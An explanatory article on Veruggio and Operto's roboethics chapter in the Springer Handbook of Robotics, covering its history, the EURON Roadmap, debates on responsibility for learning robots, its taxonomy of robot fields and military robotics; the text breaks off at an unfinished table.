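# "Roboethics: Social and Ethical Implications of Robotics", the Veruggio and Operto chapter in the Springer Handbook of Robotics

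## What is the chapter, and where did it come from?

"Roboethics: Social and Ethical Implications of Robotics" is chapter 64 (pages 1499–1524), the last in Bruno Siciliano and Oussama Khatib's *Springer Handbook of Robotics* (2008), a reference work of more than 1,650 pages for engineers and researchers. Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist, and Fiorella Operto, a scholar of the philosophy of science, wrote it. Its DOI ends in 65 because Springer's site numbers the handbook's introduction as 1. For the second edition, Veruggio and Operto wrote a new version with the American roboticist George Bekey, titled *Roboethics* (2016).

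The chapter presents an applied ethics for the people who design, make and use robots. In the abstract, which Italy's National Research Council has on file as Veruggio (2008), *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto predict that growing numbers of robots will cause wide social and economic changes, and they want designers, users, the public and policymakers to be ready. They then review the words "robot" and "robotics" and the relations between science and ethics, introduce the new field, and finish with a taxonomy of ethical problems by type of robot. Springer charges for the full text, but the abstract, list of abbreviations and bibliography are free.

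Veruggio spent most of his career building machines for difficult places. According to *The Pransky interview* (2017), by Joanne Pransky, he earned a degree in electronic engineering in Genoa in 1980 and then designed fail-safe control systems for Italian railway stations. In 1984 he joined the National Research Council, where he founded a robotics department and ran it until 2003. He led the first Italian underwater robotics campaigns in Antarctica, in 1993, 1997 and 2001, and one in the Arctic in 2002. On the last two expeditions he experimented with controlling robots over the internet and held live science sessions with Italian schools.

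A short biography from Fondazione Bassetti (2008), an Italian foundation, describes Operto as a scholar of the philosophy and ethics of science who worked on explaining research to the public and helped start a series of popular science books. In 2000 she and Veruggio founded the School of Robotics in Genoa, an association that teaches robotics to young people and the public. When she died in 2026, euRobotics, the European robotics association, remembered her mainly as an educator. Veruggio, a field engineer, and Operto, a populariser, were unusual founders for a branch of ethics. Their backgrounds probably explain why roboethics began with public meetings and a working document, and acquired much theory only later.

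In a joint interview, *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2010), Veruggio defines roboethics as "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users", and rules out an "ethical chip" in the hardware or ethical behaviour in the software. In his longer definition, the field should develop scientific, cultural and technical tools that groups with different beliefs can share. These tools should encourage robotics that benefits society and individuals, and help to prevent its misuse against humankind.

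Machine ethics is the study of how a machine could itself make moral decisions. If a robot looks after an old man at home, roboethics covers whether a company should sell it and who is responsible for an injury, while machine ethics covers how the robot should weigh his wishes against his health when he refuses his medicine. The two fields overlap, because an engineer has to write the rule the robot follows, and that engineer has responsibilities too. Operto, in *Elementi di roboetica* (2018), deals with this by treating machine ethics as a second level that derives from roboethics. Others use the terms more loosely. According to IRI's *Outreach initiative*, a page from a university robotics institute, "roboethics" now generally has three meanings, of which Veruggio's is the strict one.

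### From technoethics to roboethics

Around 2000, several well-known scientists and technologists publicly expressed concern about robots. Veruggio cites two of them in *The Birth of Roboethics* (2005). Joseph Rotblat, a nuclear physicist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, warned of thinking computers and of robots that could copy themselves. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species.

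The first name for an ethics of robots was "technoethics", the theologian José María Galván's term for the ethical dimension of technology. Galván, of the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, used it in 2001 at a workshop on humanoid robots at Waseda University in Tokyo. The idea grew out of his collaboration with Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. Galván presented it to a larger robotics audience at the 2002 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) and published it in the *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* in December 2003. His term covered all technology, and Veruggio wanted one only for robots.

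Sources differ on when Veruggio coined the word "roboethics". His *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), the fullest early record, gives 2002, as does Pransky. The handbook chapter's abstract dates the proposal of the new ethics to "2001/2002", and Operto later dated its birth to 2003. The difference matters little. Veruggio's *Roboethics* (2010) dates the first official use of the word to 2004, which is consistent with the other accounts.

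Veruggio chose the word with some care for its effect. In the Roadmap he points out that it recalls "bioethics", and argues that naming a thing gives it reality. (He backs this with a Latin tag, *nomina sunt consequentia rerum*, which in fact means the reverse: names follow from things.)

The term "roboethics" was first used officially at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, on 30 and 31 January 2004. The School of Robotics organised the symposium with Dario's laboratory and a theological institute in Rome. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists met with roboticists in Sanremo, in the villa where Alfred Nobel lived his last years.

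The meeting's conclusions are less well documented than its attendance, but one observation from it has lasted. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui sorted the roboticists' attitudes into three groups. Some regarded their work as strictly technical and saw no moral responsibility in it. Others cared about short-term questions, such as whether a robot respects social conventions. The rest asked long-term questions, such as whether rich countries should develop robotics differently so that poor countries would gain more from it.

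The symposium also proposed a standing committee. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, a large professional body for robotics researchers, set one up in the same year, with Dario, Ron Arkin and Kazuo Tanie as members. They organised a workshop on roboethics at ICRA, one of the society's conferences, in Barcelona on 18 April 2005, about fifteen months after Sanremo. This quick progress is better evidence of the organisers' energy and contacts than of wide interest among roboticists.

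### The Roadmap

EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, linked research groups and had funding from the European Commission. In February 2005 (the date is Operto's), it agreed to pay for a "Research Atelier" on roboethics, a working meeting of several days. The School of Robotics had proposed the meeting together with Sant'Anna and LAAS, a French national laboratory in Toulouse. At Barcelona, Veruggio announced that it would be held in Rome in October 2005, but it took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006.

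The organisers picked participants for their earlier work on the subject, their openness to other cultures and their interest in applied ethics. Each had to prepare a main contribution in their own field and some smaller ones on other topics. This was a sensible way to write a document quickly. But it left out Cerqui's first group, the engineers who saw no moral side to their work, so we can't infer from the document what roboticists in general thought.

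The chapter draws on a taxonomy in the EURON Roboethics Roadmap, whose July 2006 release is 42 pages long. Veruggio says more than 50 scientists and technologists, from the sciences and the humanities, contributed to the roadmap. Its stated aims were to assess the ethical issues in robotics research and development systematically, to increase understanding of them, and to promote further study across disciplines. The taxonomy takes up about a third of the roadmap. Most of the rest collects material from elsewhere on ethical theories, codes of conduct, human rights charters and organisations with related interests.

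Veruggio called the Roadmap an "Open Work", a directory of topics for parliaments, laboratories, industry, schools and the press to extend. He was unusually explicit about what it was not. It was not a survey of the state of the art, because robotics was changing almost daily and other bodies were already mapping it. It was not a list of questions with answers, because he thought there were no easy answers. It also could not be a declaration of principles, because nobody had given the people in Genoa the authority to issue one. This last refusal looks deliberate next to the World Robot Declaration, which the Roadmap quotes and which participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, had signed in February 2004. The signatories declared that the next generation of robots would contribute to a safe and peaceful society, while the Roadmap makes no claim as confident as that.

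Veruggio also limited the Roadmap to the next ten years, half the span of EURON's own technical roadmap for robotics research, because one could reasonably infer developments within a decade from existing machines. This excluded consciousness, free will and emotions in robots, as well as robots' rights. For the same reason, the Roadmap addresses the ethics of designers, manufacturers and users, and leaves any artificial ethics inside the robot for later. Veruggio also thought that roboethics had to become established in society before there would be a basis for building ethics into control systems. In the 2010 interview, he said that people should secure human rights for everyone on earth before they discussed rights for robots.

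The Roadmap fell short of the original plan in one respect. In Barcelona, Veruggio had promised a general survey of the main ethical paradigms in different cultures, religions and faiths, and a "Rosetta Stone" that would adjust ethical guidelines to each of them. The finished document's section on intercultural understanding is mostly a list of organisations, from the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs to the World Transhumanist Association. It notes that cultures differ over life, dignity and privacy but offers no way to translate between them, which may have been too much to produce in five days in Genoa.

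### Why start before anything had gone wrong?

Veruggio and Operto draw on the history of other sciences to argue that roboticists should address ethics early. Veruggio writes in the Roadmap that researchers in nuclear physics, bioengineering and computer science had to face the ethics of their work because of dramatic events or public concern. In many countries, a shocked public then demanded that research be stopped or strictly controlled. Robotics was growing fast and was likely to face the same scrutiny within a few years. But it had not yet had a comparable disaster, so roboticists could still work out their ethics before having to do so "under the pressure of grievous events".

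Veruggio and Operto have two motives, which they do not always keep apart. They want to protect people from harm, and they also want to protect robotics from the public, since a field that regulates itself in time may avoid a ban. In the 2010 interview, Veruggio worries that myths about rebellious robots could lead people to obstruct advanced research. He also gives a third, more political reason. He thinks economic and political forces steer robotics more than any inner logic of technical progress does, so engineers who stay out of the debate leave the direction of the field to multinational corporations.

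The historical argument has two weak points. The first is its choice of examples. In 2005 Veruggio named only nuclear physics and genetic engineering, and in 2006 he added computer science, which is the weakest of the three. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was writing about automation and society around 1950, well before computers commonly alarmed the public, and the handbook chapter's own bibliography lists his books. The claim that robotics had a clean record is also doubtful. The Roadmap says that robotics had not yet met "practical ethical cases" or dramatic situations, yet a year earlier, in Barcelona, Veruggio had written that "intelligent" weapons were already killing people. The claim can be defended if it means only that no single event had yet turned the public against robots. He probably meant this, and it is enough to support the practical conclusion, because an ethics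 developed before a scandal has more time and less anger to deal with.

### From the Roadmap to the handbook

EURON put the Roadmap on its website in 2006. That December, Veruggio and Operto published a shorter account, *Roboethics* (2006), in the *International Review of Information Ethics*. It repeats whole passages of the Roadmap almost word for word, including the ten-year limit and the list of things the Roadmap is not. The Roadmap was officially presented at ICRA in Rome in April 2007, and the handbook came out in 2008. According to its abstract, the chapter bases its taxonomy on the Roadmap and on three years of discussion between roboticists and scholars of the humanities.

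How and when the editors commissioned the chapter is unknown. Siciliano and Khatib write in their preface that they began the project in May 2002, had assembled more than 150 contributors by early 2005, recruited a few more during review, and had most chapters in final form by the end of summer 2007. In *The Complete Book of Robots*, a 2008 interview in the magazine Miller-McCune, Siciliano says that the editors identified the topics and then tried to recruit the best authors for each, but he does not mention this chapter.

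The handbook's editors could have found Veruggio and Operto through people they already knew. In that interview, Siciliano says "we" formed EURON. Henrik Christensen, its founding coordinator, edited one part of the handbook. Raja Chatila, who edited another, was director of LAAS, which had backed the proposal for the Genoa meeting. Dario was also a contributor. The chapter's bibliography cites talks from a roboethics workshop in Rome on 14 April 2007, so Veruggio and Operto were still working on the text that spring or later. They may have been on the list of early 2005, a year before there was a Roadmap to draw on, or they may have been added late.

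## What does the chapter argue about robots, ethics and responsibility?

The chapter has sixteen sections, and Veruggio and Operto do not turn to particular kinds of robot until the fifteenth. According to the contents list in Siciliano and Khatib, the earlier sections cover what robotics is, what a robot is, how cultures differ in accepting robots, and then, at length, moral theories, codes and professional responsibility. Many headings repeat those of the Roadmap, where Veruggio set out his arguments two years earlier.

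### Is robotics a science of its own?

In the Roadmap, Veruggio asks whether robotics is a new science or a branch of engineering. Robotics grew out of mechanics, mathematics, control, electronics, computer science, cybernetics and artificial intelligence. He thinks it must also draw on psychology, biology, philosophy and art, because people are for the first time close to replicating "an intelligent and autonomous entity", which requires them to examine what intelligence is. Robotics would therefore unite science and the humanities, the "two cultures" that C. P. Snow described.

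In the 2010 interview, Veruggio went further and suggested that robotics might one day absorb other sciences or split into many new ones. He cited the handbook's length as proof of how complex robotics is, but a subject can fill a long handbook without being a separate science. Bernard Roth, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, gives a more modest account in the handbook's foreword. He describes several of the field's specialties, such as kinematics and control, as classical engineering subjects that researchers adapted to one type of machine. He also doubts that anyone will ever settle what a robot is. People once considered a ship's automatic gyrocompass a robot, but now they call it a control device. In Roth's view, people call a machine a robot when it does something they associate with humans, and stop once they are used to it.

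The question matters less for ethics than Veruggio seems to think, because a machine that learns its behaviour in somebody's home raises the same problems whether its makers are scientists or engineers. His point about language is more useful. He warns in the Roadmap that words such as "autonomy", "learning" and "consciousness" don't mean the same thing for humans, animals and machines. In 2010 he proposed marking the machine version with a star, so that people have intelligence and robots have intelligence*. Otherwise, he thought, people would reason that dogs have four legs, this thing has four legs, and so this thing is a dog. He did not always follow his own advice. On the first page of the Roadmap's introduction he uses the word without a star when he calls robots "the first alien intelligence" that humanity will have met.

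### Who is to blame when a robot has learned to do harm?

Veruggio explains in the Roadmap why learning makes responsibility difficult to assign. Designers give a robot models of the world, and the robot then adjusts its behaviour by trial and error and evaluating the results, so it can act in ways its designers could not predict. Suppose a robot in an old man's home has learned over some months to bring his meals quickly down a narrow hall, and one day it knocks him over and breaks his hip. The Roadmap gives four answers to the question "What is a robot?", and all four appear in the chapter's headings. Veruggio does not apply them to an accident, but they lead to quite different verdicts on this one.

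Many people regard robots as mere machines, with no more autonomy than their designers gave them. On this view, roboethics is a kind of engineering ethics, and the family of a man harmed by a robot should hold the manufacturer responsible, as they would with a faulty lift. But perhaps nobody could have foreseen the fault. In a 2006 article, Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini examined the limits on predicting and explaining the behaviour of robots that learn from experience, and asked who should then bear moral responsibility and liability. The abstract appears in *The Quest for Roboethics*, a survey of the field (Capurro, 2011). One possible rule is that manufacturers who sell robots that learn must pay for the harm they cause, even if nobody foresaw it.

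Galván argues that robots have an ethical dimension because technology is one of the ways humans differ from animals. In this view, a robot, like language, is a symbolic device that people make to extend their powers and to act with charity. The robot itself can't be blamed for the accident, since Galván held that machines lack free will. But if robots carry out human purposes, more people share responsibility for it, including the relatives who replaced a visiting carer with a robot, even if the engineering was sound.

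Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, treats robots as artificial moral agents that can do good or evil, and have it done to them, whether or not they have minds. On this view, one can say that the robot did something bad without asking what it felt or meant, and its owner could retrain it or switch it off on moral grounds. But Floridi's agents need not have responsibility, so a court would still have to find a person to pay. The philosopher John Sullins sets a stricter test in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006). He argues that a robot is a real moral agent if it is significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, if its behaviour makes sense only when one ascribes to it an intention to do good or harm, and if it shows that it understands its responsibility to others. Such a robot would have responsibilities and rights of its own. The robot in the hall might meet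 the first condition, but hardly the third.

J. Storrs Hall, whose book *Beyond AI* is in the chapter's bibliography, expects robots to become a new species with consciences, morally and intellectually superior to humans. Such a robot would itself be responsible for the fall. Its makers would no longer be responsible, like parents whose child has grown up, a comparison Peter Asaro makes in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006). In 2010 Veruggio complained of having to listen to discussions of robots as a superior species, and blamed roboticists for spreading such legends out of narcissism.

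Setting out the four views without choosing was fair, since people at the meetings held all of them, but it leaves an engineer without a verdict. By 2010 Veruggio had more or less given one. He defined a robot as an autonomous machine that gathers information about its surroundings and uses it to follow instructions, and he held that only human beings, who have reason and free will, can bear moral responsibility. This combines the mere-machine view with Galván's, and in the old man's case it means that some person or company is always accountable.

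### Do cultures differ in accepting robots?

Veruggio writes in the Roadmap that European literature repeatedly depicts automata that rebel and inventions that people misuse, while in Japanese mythology machines are "always beneficial and friendly to humanity". In another abstract that Capurro reproduces, Naho Kitano connects Japan's welcoming attitude to robots with animism and with *rinri*, the Japanese term for ethics. Veruggio said in 2010 that Japan and South Korea were already drafting guidelines for robots in a pragmatic way because their publics trusted technology, and that their example might encourage Europeans and Americans to do the same.

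"Always" is too strong. In the Greek myth, the sculptor Pygmalion falls in love with his statue and it comes to life, and nothing in the story condemns him for making it. On the Japanese side, Stefan Krebs used the Astro Boy comics to study ethical conflicts between humans and robots in manga, in an article from the same journal issue as Veruggio and Operto's 2006 paper. Comics are not mythology, so Krebs does not refute the claim about old stories, but comics are probably a better guide to what living people think of robots.

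Later research also counts against a simple contrast between Europe and Japan. According to the Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age*, research to date may not fully support divisions as strict as the writer Thomas Ramge's 2018 claim that robots are enemies in Europe and friends in Japan. Europeans also disagree among themselves. After a demonstration with a humanoid robot, Italian psychology students were positive about using one in clinical practice, while English students were negative. In a survey by Stefania Operto (not Fiorella), answers varied considerably between social and demographic groups. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh accepts that Japanese attitudes differ from European and American ones, but adds in *Personal Robots, Appearance, and Human Good* (2009) that individuals in nursing homes respond differently to the same robot, and that people who grow up with robots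 will experience them differently from people who meet them in old age.

So nationality seems to be one influence among several, and a designer can't infer someone's attitude from it alone. Veruggio's practical conclusion still holds, because guidelines have to suit people with different attitudes.

### What are the borrowed tools for?

Fiorella Operto said in 2010 that "Roboethics was not born without parents", and much of the chapter's groundwork covers the sources it draws on, which are moral theory, computer ethics and the codes of older professions. The Roadmap introduces three dominant moral theories in a few lines each. To decide whether the old man's robot should film him all day to detect falls, a utilitarian would compare the injuries prevented with the distress caused. A contractualist would ask which rule about filming rational people would agree on in advance, and a follower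 of Kant would ask whether filming him without his consent breaches a duty, however many falls it prevents. Veruggio doesn't rank the theories or the thirteen principles that follow, which run from human dignity to responsibility towards the biosphere. An engineer can use them to identify what a disagreement is about, but not to settle it.

Computer and information ethics supplied a more practical tool called PAPA, which the chapter's list of abbreviations spells out as privacy, accuracy, intellectual property and access. In the Roadmap, each letter stands for a set of questions. Before the robot ships, the engineer who fits the camera can ask what the man may keep to himself (privacy), who compensates him if the robot reports a fall that never happened (accuracy), who owns the footage (intellectual property) and who has a right to watch it (access). PAPA covers only information, so it doesn't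 address physical harm, such as a robot breaking someone's hip.

Veruggio and Operto use the precautionary principle to address physical harm. They take their wording from the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect. Applied strictly, this would keep every machine whose learned behaviour nobody can predict in the laboratory. Veruggio and Operto quote Tamburrini's warning that precaution should not paralyse science, but they offer no test of how much risk is too much. They also derive non-discrimination, informed consent and data protection from the principle, but these don't follow from it, and each has better support elsewhere.

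Professional codes set out what engineers owe the public and their clients. Under the guidelines Veruggio quotes from an American engineering body, engineers should treat public safety, health and welfare as "paramount" and work only within their competence. They should also be faithful agents of their clients, but safety comes before loyalty. An engineer whose manager wants to release an untested robot can cite this rule. Whether that works depends on how much force the code has, so Veruggio goes through ten types of document, from oaths to laws, and explains how binding each one is. For example, a convention binds any state that ratifies it, while a recommendation is only advice.

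In 2010 Veruggio described a way to apply some of these tools to a single case, and credited it to Tamburrini, Capurro and others. The analyst assesses the technical risks, including how predictable the robot is, and considers them in light of shared values such as dignity and liberty and of wider cultural assumptions. Finally, the analyst checks the case against existing regulations. This is more of a method than the lists in the Roadmap, but someone must still decide what to do when dignity and safety conflict.

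### Should roboethics leave out the robot's own ethics?

Veruggio and Operto's most disputed choice was to confine roboethics to human beings. Besides the ten-year limit and the view that human rights should come first, they were moved by urgency, since military robots, terrorism with robots, and implants seemed to them serious enough to deserve their own investigation. Veruggio's later view of free will gave him a stronger argument, at least about weapons, that a state issuing a robot with a "license to kill" would be giving a decision over life to something that cannot answer for it.

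Researchers in machine ethics objected that machines' actions already have ethical consequences, whatever one thinks of their minds. Anderson and Anderson (2007) warn in *Machine Ethics* that neglecting this side of machine behaviour could have serious repercussions. Steve Torrance makes a version of the argument in his Philosophy Now article, *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics*, that is harder for Veruggio to answer, because Torrance grants him that robots will not be full members of the moral community in the foreseeable future. Torrance still sees an urgent need to make their behaviour approximate what is morally acceptable in humans, and he calls the result a "paraethics".

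Veruggio could reply that such rules are the designer's ethics put into practice, and he had already accepted some of them. In 2010 he said that people might have to limit the autonomy of robots wherever these could harm someone. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, calls a machine with built-in limits of this kind an implicit ethical agent, meaning that its hardware or programming makes it behave well. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do. A robot that cannot move fast near people is implicit, and one that weighs the old man's wishes against his health is explicit. The reply works well for the implicit robot, but the designer of the explicit one has to decide how it should reason, which is the subject Veruggio postponed.

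Asaro argues this point with the example of a robot that gets conflicting orders from two people and has to obey one of them. A human can choose how to think about such a dilemma, but someone has to build a way of choosing into the robot. He therefore wants robot ethics to cover how people act through robots, how robots should act, and how people and robots should treat each other, as parts of one question about how to share responsibility in a system of people and machines. He looks to the law for practical answers, since it already assigns responsibility to entities other than individual people, such as corporations. He also sees moral agency as a continuum from amoral to fully responsible, with children in between.

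Although Asaro criticises the human-centred choice, he agrees with Veruggio about priorities. He says a robot ethic should first prevent harm, and that the moral status of robots comes second. He warns that people will be tempted to call robots moral agents too early, to escape responsibility for what they do through the robots. This is perhaps the best defence of the human-centred choice.

The ten-year limit justifies setting aside robot consciousness, since nothing in the robotics of 2006 suggested that conscious machines, or machines with a claim to rights, would arrive so soon. But Asaro thought in the same year that robots able to learn ethical lessons were already possible in a rudimentary form, so the limit is a poor reason to set aside the robot's own ethics. Human ethics and the robot's own ethics can still be separated when assigning blame, which stays with people, but not in design,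 because whoever builds a robot that learns among people has to decide what it may learn to do.

Rafael Capurro, a philosopher of information ethics, is closer to Veruggio than the other critics are. He too distinguishes ethical thinking about robots from the attempt to build robots that reason morally, and complains that people confuse the two. He considers current questions about human–robot interaction less ambitious in theory than moral machines, but more important in practice. He cautions, however, that ethical thinking about robots is itself unfinished, because the comparative study of robot ethics across cultures is still at an early stage.

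Coeckelbergh instead criticises the Roadmap as typical of an "applied ethics" that brings moral criteria to human–robot interaction from outside. He argues that this approach is limited to questions of right and wrong, and leaves out whether living with robots would be good even if nothing went wrong. He would start from how robots appear to the people who live with them, then ask whether living with robots helps those people flourish, using a list of human capabilities inspired by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. He also criticises roboethicists for dwelling on what goes on in a robot's mind, but this doesn't apply to Veruggio, who said in 2010 that the human feels the emotion and the robot only displays it. His criticism about the good life is fairer. Veruggio and Operto do worry about addiction and attachment to machines, but they treat these as hazards to control. Their tools can help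 an engineer stop the robot from knocking the old man over, but offer much less guidance on whether he should spend his days with it.

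## How does the chapter sort ethical problems, and what did it take from the Roadmap?

In the fifteenth section of the chapter, Veruggio and Operto sort ethical problems by type of robot, so that an engineer who builds surgical robots can look up what might go wrong with them. They took the scheme from the Roadmap, where Veruggio describes the machines in each of eight fields and then lists benefits, problems and recommendations, mostly in single lines. Industrial robots, for example, raise productivity and relieve people of dangerous or dehumanising work. The problems are lost jobs and technical dependability, and Veruggio recommends courses in new skills and help for workers who have to change occupation.

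Robotics organisations already classified robots by technology or application. Veruggio preferred to group them by the "shared homogeneity of the problems of interface towards the society", which roughly means by the kinds of problems they cause for society. But he adds that he followed, with few changes, the classification in EURON's technical roadmap. This is hard to reconcile with his first aim, because EURON wrote the roadmap to plan research, and robots that share a research agenda need not share ethical problems. An autonomous tractor and a planetary rover both count as outdoor robots because they have to cross rough ground, but only the tractor can run over a farm worker. The chapter's abstract describes the taxonomy more plainly, as covering the main "applicative fields" of robotics.

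Veruggio also set himself the rules of analysing the current situation rather than an imaginable one and putting practical issues before theory. He followed the second rule better than the first. The Roadmap covers humanoids first and gives them more space than any other field, although in 2006 they were still mostly laboratory machines. He compares the effort to build them to the mission to the Moon. The Roadmap lists two problems for industrial robots, which he calls the main field of research, application and manufacturing.

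### From eight fields to fifteen

The chapter keeps the order of the Roadmap's fields but spreads them over fifteen subsections, according to the contents list in Siciliano and Khatib.

| Roadmap, release 1.1 (July 2006) | Chapter, section 64.15 (2008) |
|---|---|
| Humanoids | Humanoids; artificial body |
| Advanced production systems | Industrial robotics |
| Adaptive robot servants and intelligent homes | Adaptive robot servants |
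| Network robotics | Distributed robotic systems |
| Outdoor robotics | Outdoor robotics |
| Health care and life quality | Surgical robotics; biorobotics; biomechatronics; health care and quality of life |
| Military robotics | Military robotics |
| Edutainment | Educational robot kits; robot toys; entertainment robotics; robotic art |

Veruggio and Operto divided three of the Roadmap's fields and left the other five whole. Most of the extra headings were already sub-headings in the Roadmap, including surgical robotics, artificial body and all four parts of "edutainment" (education and entertainment). The exception is biomechatronics, which combines mechanics and electronics with the living body, as in a powered artificial hand. Veruggio had already listed biomechatronic prostheses under biorobotics, however.

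The chapter drops the Roadmap's headings for artificial minds, intelligent homes, robotics in computational biology and three kinds of military robotics. It may still cover these topics under other headings, but Veruggio and Operto (2007) had already left computational biology off the list of fields in their slides, *The Roboethics Roadmap*, for the Rome workshop in April 2007. The slides still had eight fields, so the division into fifteen probably dates from the writing of the chapter.

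The Roadmap kept changing. According to the timetable on the last slide, Veruggio and Operto circulated release 1.0 among the Genoa participants in May 2006 and release 1.1 among selected scholars that September, although the cover of release 1.1 is dated July. They circulated release 1.2 through internet forums in January 2007 and presented release 1.3 in Rome in April. Some differences between the chapter and release 1.1 may therefore have first appeared in a later release.

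Outside the taxonomy, the chapter keeps the Roadmap's four views of a robot and headings including "Specificity of Robotics", "Conditions for Implementation" and "Operativeness of the Principles". The Roadmap starts with ethics and reaches robotics about halfway through, but Veruggio and Operto start with robots, so engineers read familiar material before the moral theories. They also added headings on the harmonisation of principles and on professional responsibility. The chapter has no heading for the Roadmap's final recommendations, in which Veruggio asked for a special interest group inside EURON, a roboethics community modelled on bioethics committees, and more public discussion. He also wanted the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, to take up the subject. These requests suited a document for a European research network better than a reference work for engineers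 everywhere.

### Humanoid robots

Veruggio chose humanoids as the one field to present in his 2006 paper, also called *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, which was for a conference on humanoid robots. They were also the only worked example on the Rome slides. He thought that humanoids raise nearly all the problems of the other fields, because they combine the features of most robots and would work in homes, schools, hospitals and offices.

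Most of the problems Veruggio lists specifically for humanoids come from learning, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. A robot may wrongly count a bad action as a success and repeat it. After an accident, it may be impossible to trace how the robot assessed the situation. If several identical robots work in the same building, it may be unclear which one was involved.

His recommendations correspond to these problems. He wanted working groups inside standards committees to study international rules for commercial robots, and he suggested what the rules should require. Operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when its correct behaviour "is not guaranteed". Suppose the robot in the earlier example, which knocked an old man over in his hall, had learned to hurry because it scored every quick meal delivery as a success. Under this rule, a carer could have capped its speed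 in the hall. A recorder like an aircraft's black box would show afterwards what the robot had done, and investigators could use a serial number, like a car's, to identify it and trace its maker. Veruggio also asked for hardware and software keys to stop outsiders from misusing the robot, and for encryption and passwords to protect the data it collects.

These are the most useful pages of the Roadmap because an engineer could act on them immediately, but they leave difficult decisions open. Nobody can guarantee how a learning robot will behave in a house its designers have never seen. Read literally, the rule would therefore require the operator to limit the robot all the time, leaving it few chances to apply what it learned. A workable rule needs to specify a tolerated level of risk, which Veruggio doesn't give.

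The recorder also may not explain why the robot acted as it did. Veruggio lists neural networks among the techniques for humanoid minds, and these store what they learn as a large set of numbers that people can't easily read. A recording could show that the robot detected the old man and did not slow down, but not why. That would often be enough for a court, which mainly needs to know whether the robot detected him and whether somebody had switched off the speed limit. But a recorder good enough for this would also record the man's life at home. Veruggio includes "Privacy vs. traceability of actions" among the issues on which cultures may differ, yet he recommends both the recorder and the encryption without saying who should hold the key.

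The wider social problems get much less attention. Veruggio forecasts unemployment, unhealthy attachment and disturbed children, and he warns that humanoids, well before becoming conscious, could be an extraordinary tool for controlling people. In response, he recommends cross-cultural training to help engineers monitor the long-term effects of their work, and he wants roboticists to adopt the spirit of the World Robot Declaration from Fukuoka. The second request is odd in a document that is explicitly not a declaration of principles, and it does not appear among the humanoid recommendations on the 2007 slides.

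Regulators have since adopted some similar ideas. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers machines whose behaviour evolves as they operate. It requires manufacturers to keep such machines within a defined task and space, and to make it possible to record data on their safety-related decisions. For humanoids, the International Organization for Standardization was working in 2025 on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. It covers a hazard missing from Veruggio's list. Cutting the power makes most robots safe, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto someone. Its off switch, the simplest limit on its autonomy, therefore needs careful design.

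### Military robots

The Roadmap's military field has three parts. Intelligent weapons include autonomous tanks, missiles, unmanned aircraft and torpedoes. Robot soldiers are humanoids that would replace people one for one on patrol or in urban combat. "Superhumans" are human soldiers with exoskeletons and artificial senses. Veruggio lists four benefits: superior strength, fewer deaths in the army with the robots, better performance from enhanced soldiers, and "Unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans".

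The last of these is the most contentious, and it is hard to reconcile with one of the problems on the next page, the "Assignment of liability for misbehaviours or crimes". An autonomous tank that has learned to recognise enemy vehicles might fire on a bus, even though its programmers did not write the rule that picked out the bus and its commander did not choose it as a target. The tank feels no anger or fear, so it would not take revenge as some soldiers do, but punishing it would also be pointless. Veruggio uses the same words about liability for household robots, where a law could require the manufacturer to pay. Compensation is a poor answer to a possible war crime, because courts look for a guilty person and might not find one here.

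The other problems on the list include the complexity of a hostile environment, unpredictability due to learning, and stress in teams of humans and robots. Soldiers may also have trouble telling humans from robots. The list omits civilian deaths and the problem of telling soldiers from civilians. This is surprising, because one of Veruggio's reasons for starting with human ethics was that military robots might be used against populations without such technology. The listed benefits and most of the listed problems are those of the side that owns the robots.

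His recommendations are mild. He asks for public debate on the problems facing democracies, critical thinking among roboticists who work on military programmes, and working groups within existing organisations on compliance with international regulations. For commercial robots such as the household humanoid, he proposes a recorder, a serial number and a limit on autonomy, but he proposes none of these for an autonomous tank.

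One explanation is that Veruggio thought it too early for answers. In *Model behaviour*, an article in *The Engineer*, he welcomes South Korea's plan for an ethical charter for robots but expects it to take some time, because a charter should contain answers and roboethics was still "identifying the real questions". This explains why he did not propose a ban on autonomous weapons. It doesn't explain why he treated the humanoids differently, since a recorder would be as useful for investigating the bus as the fall, and requiring one would not settle any deep question.

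The law professor Andreas Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that governments were still divided in November 2026. At a Geneva conference of the 128 states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons. They did agree to start developing international rules, an outcome Ziegler calls a minimal consensus.

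By the middle of the conference, 98 states wanted to go further and supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a news report by the campaign Stop Killer Robots. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to keep force under "meaningful human control" without delay. The 98 states want a new regulation, whereas Veruggio's working groups were to help people comply with existing ones. The public debate he recommended has taken place.

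### Does sorting by type of robot work?

Sorting problems by field makes them easy to find. It also makes it easier to see who should carry out a recommendation than sorting by issues such as "privacy" or "safety" would, because different bodies are responsible for different fields. Veruggio wants psychologists to monitor the effects of robot toys on children, consumer organisations to check the safety of products, and environmental organisations to promote research on how outdoor robots affect nature.

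The cost is that the same problems keep coming back, often in the same words, and are sometimes missing where a reader would expect them. This is where a few of them appear in the Roadmap's lists of problems:

| Problem | Fields that list it |
|---|---|
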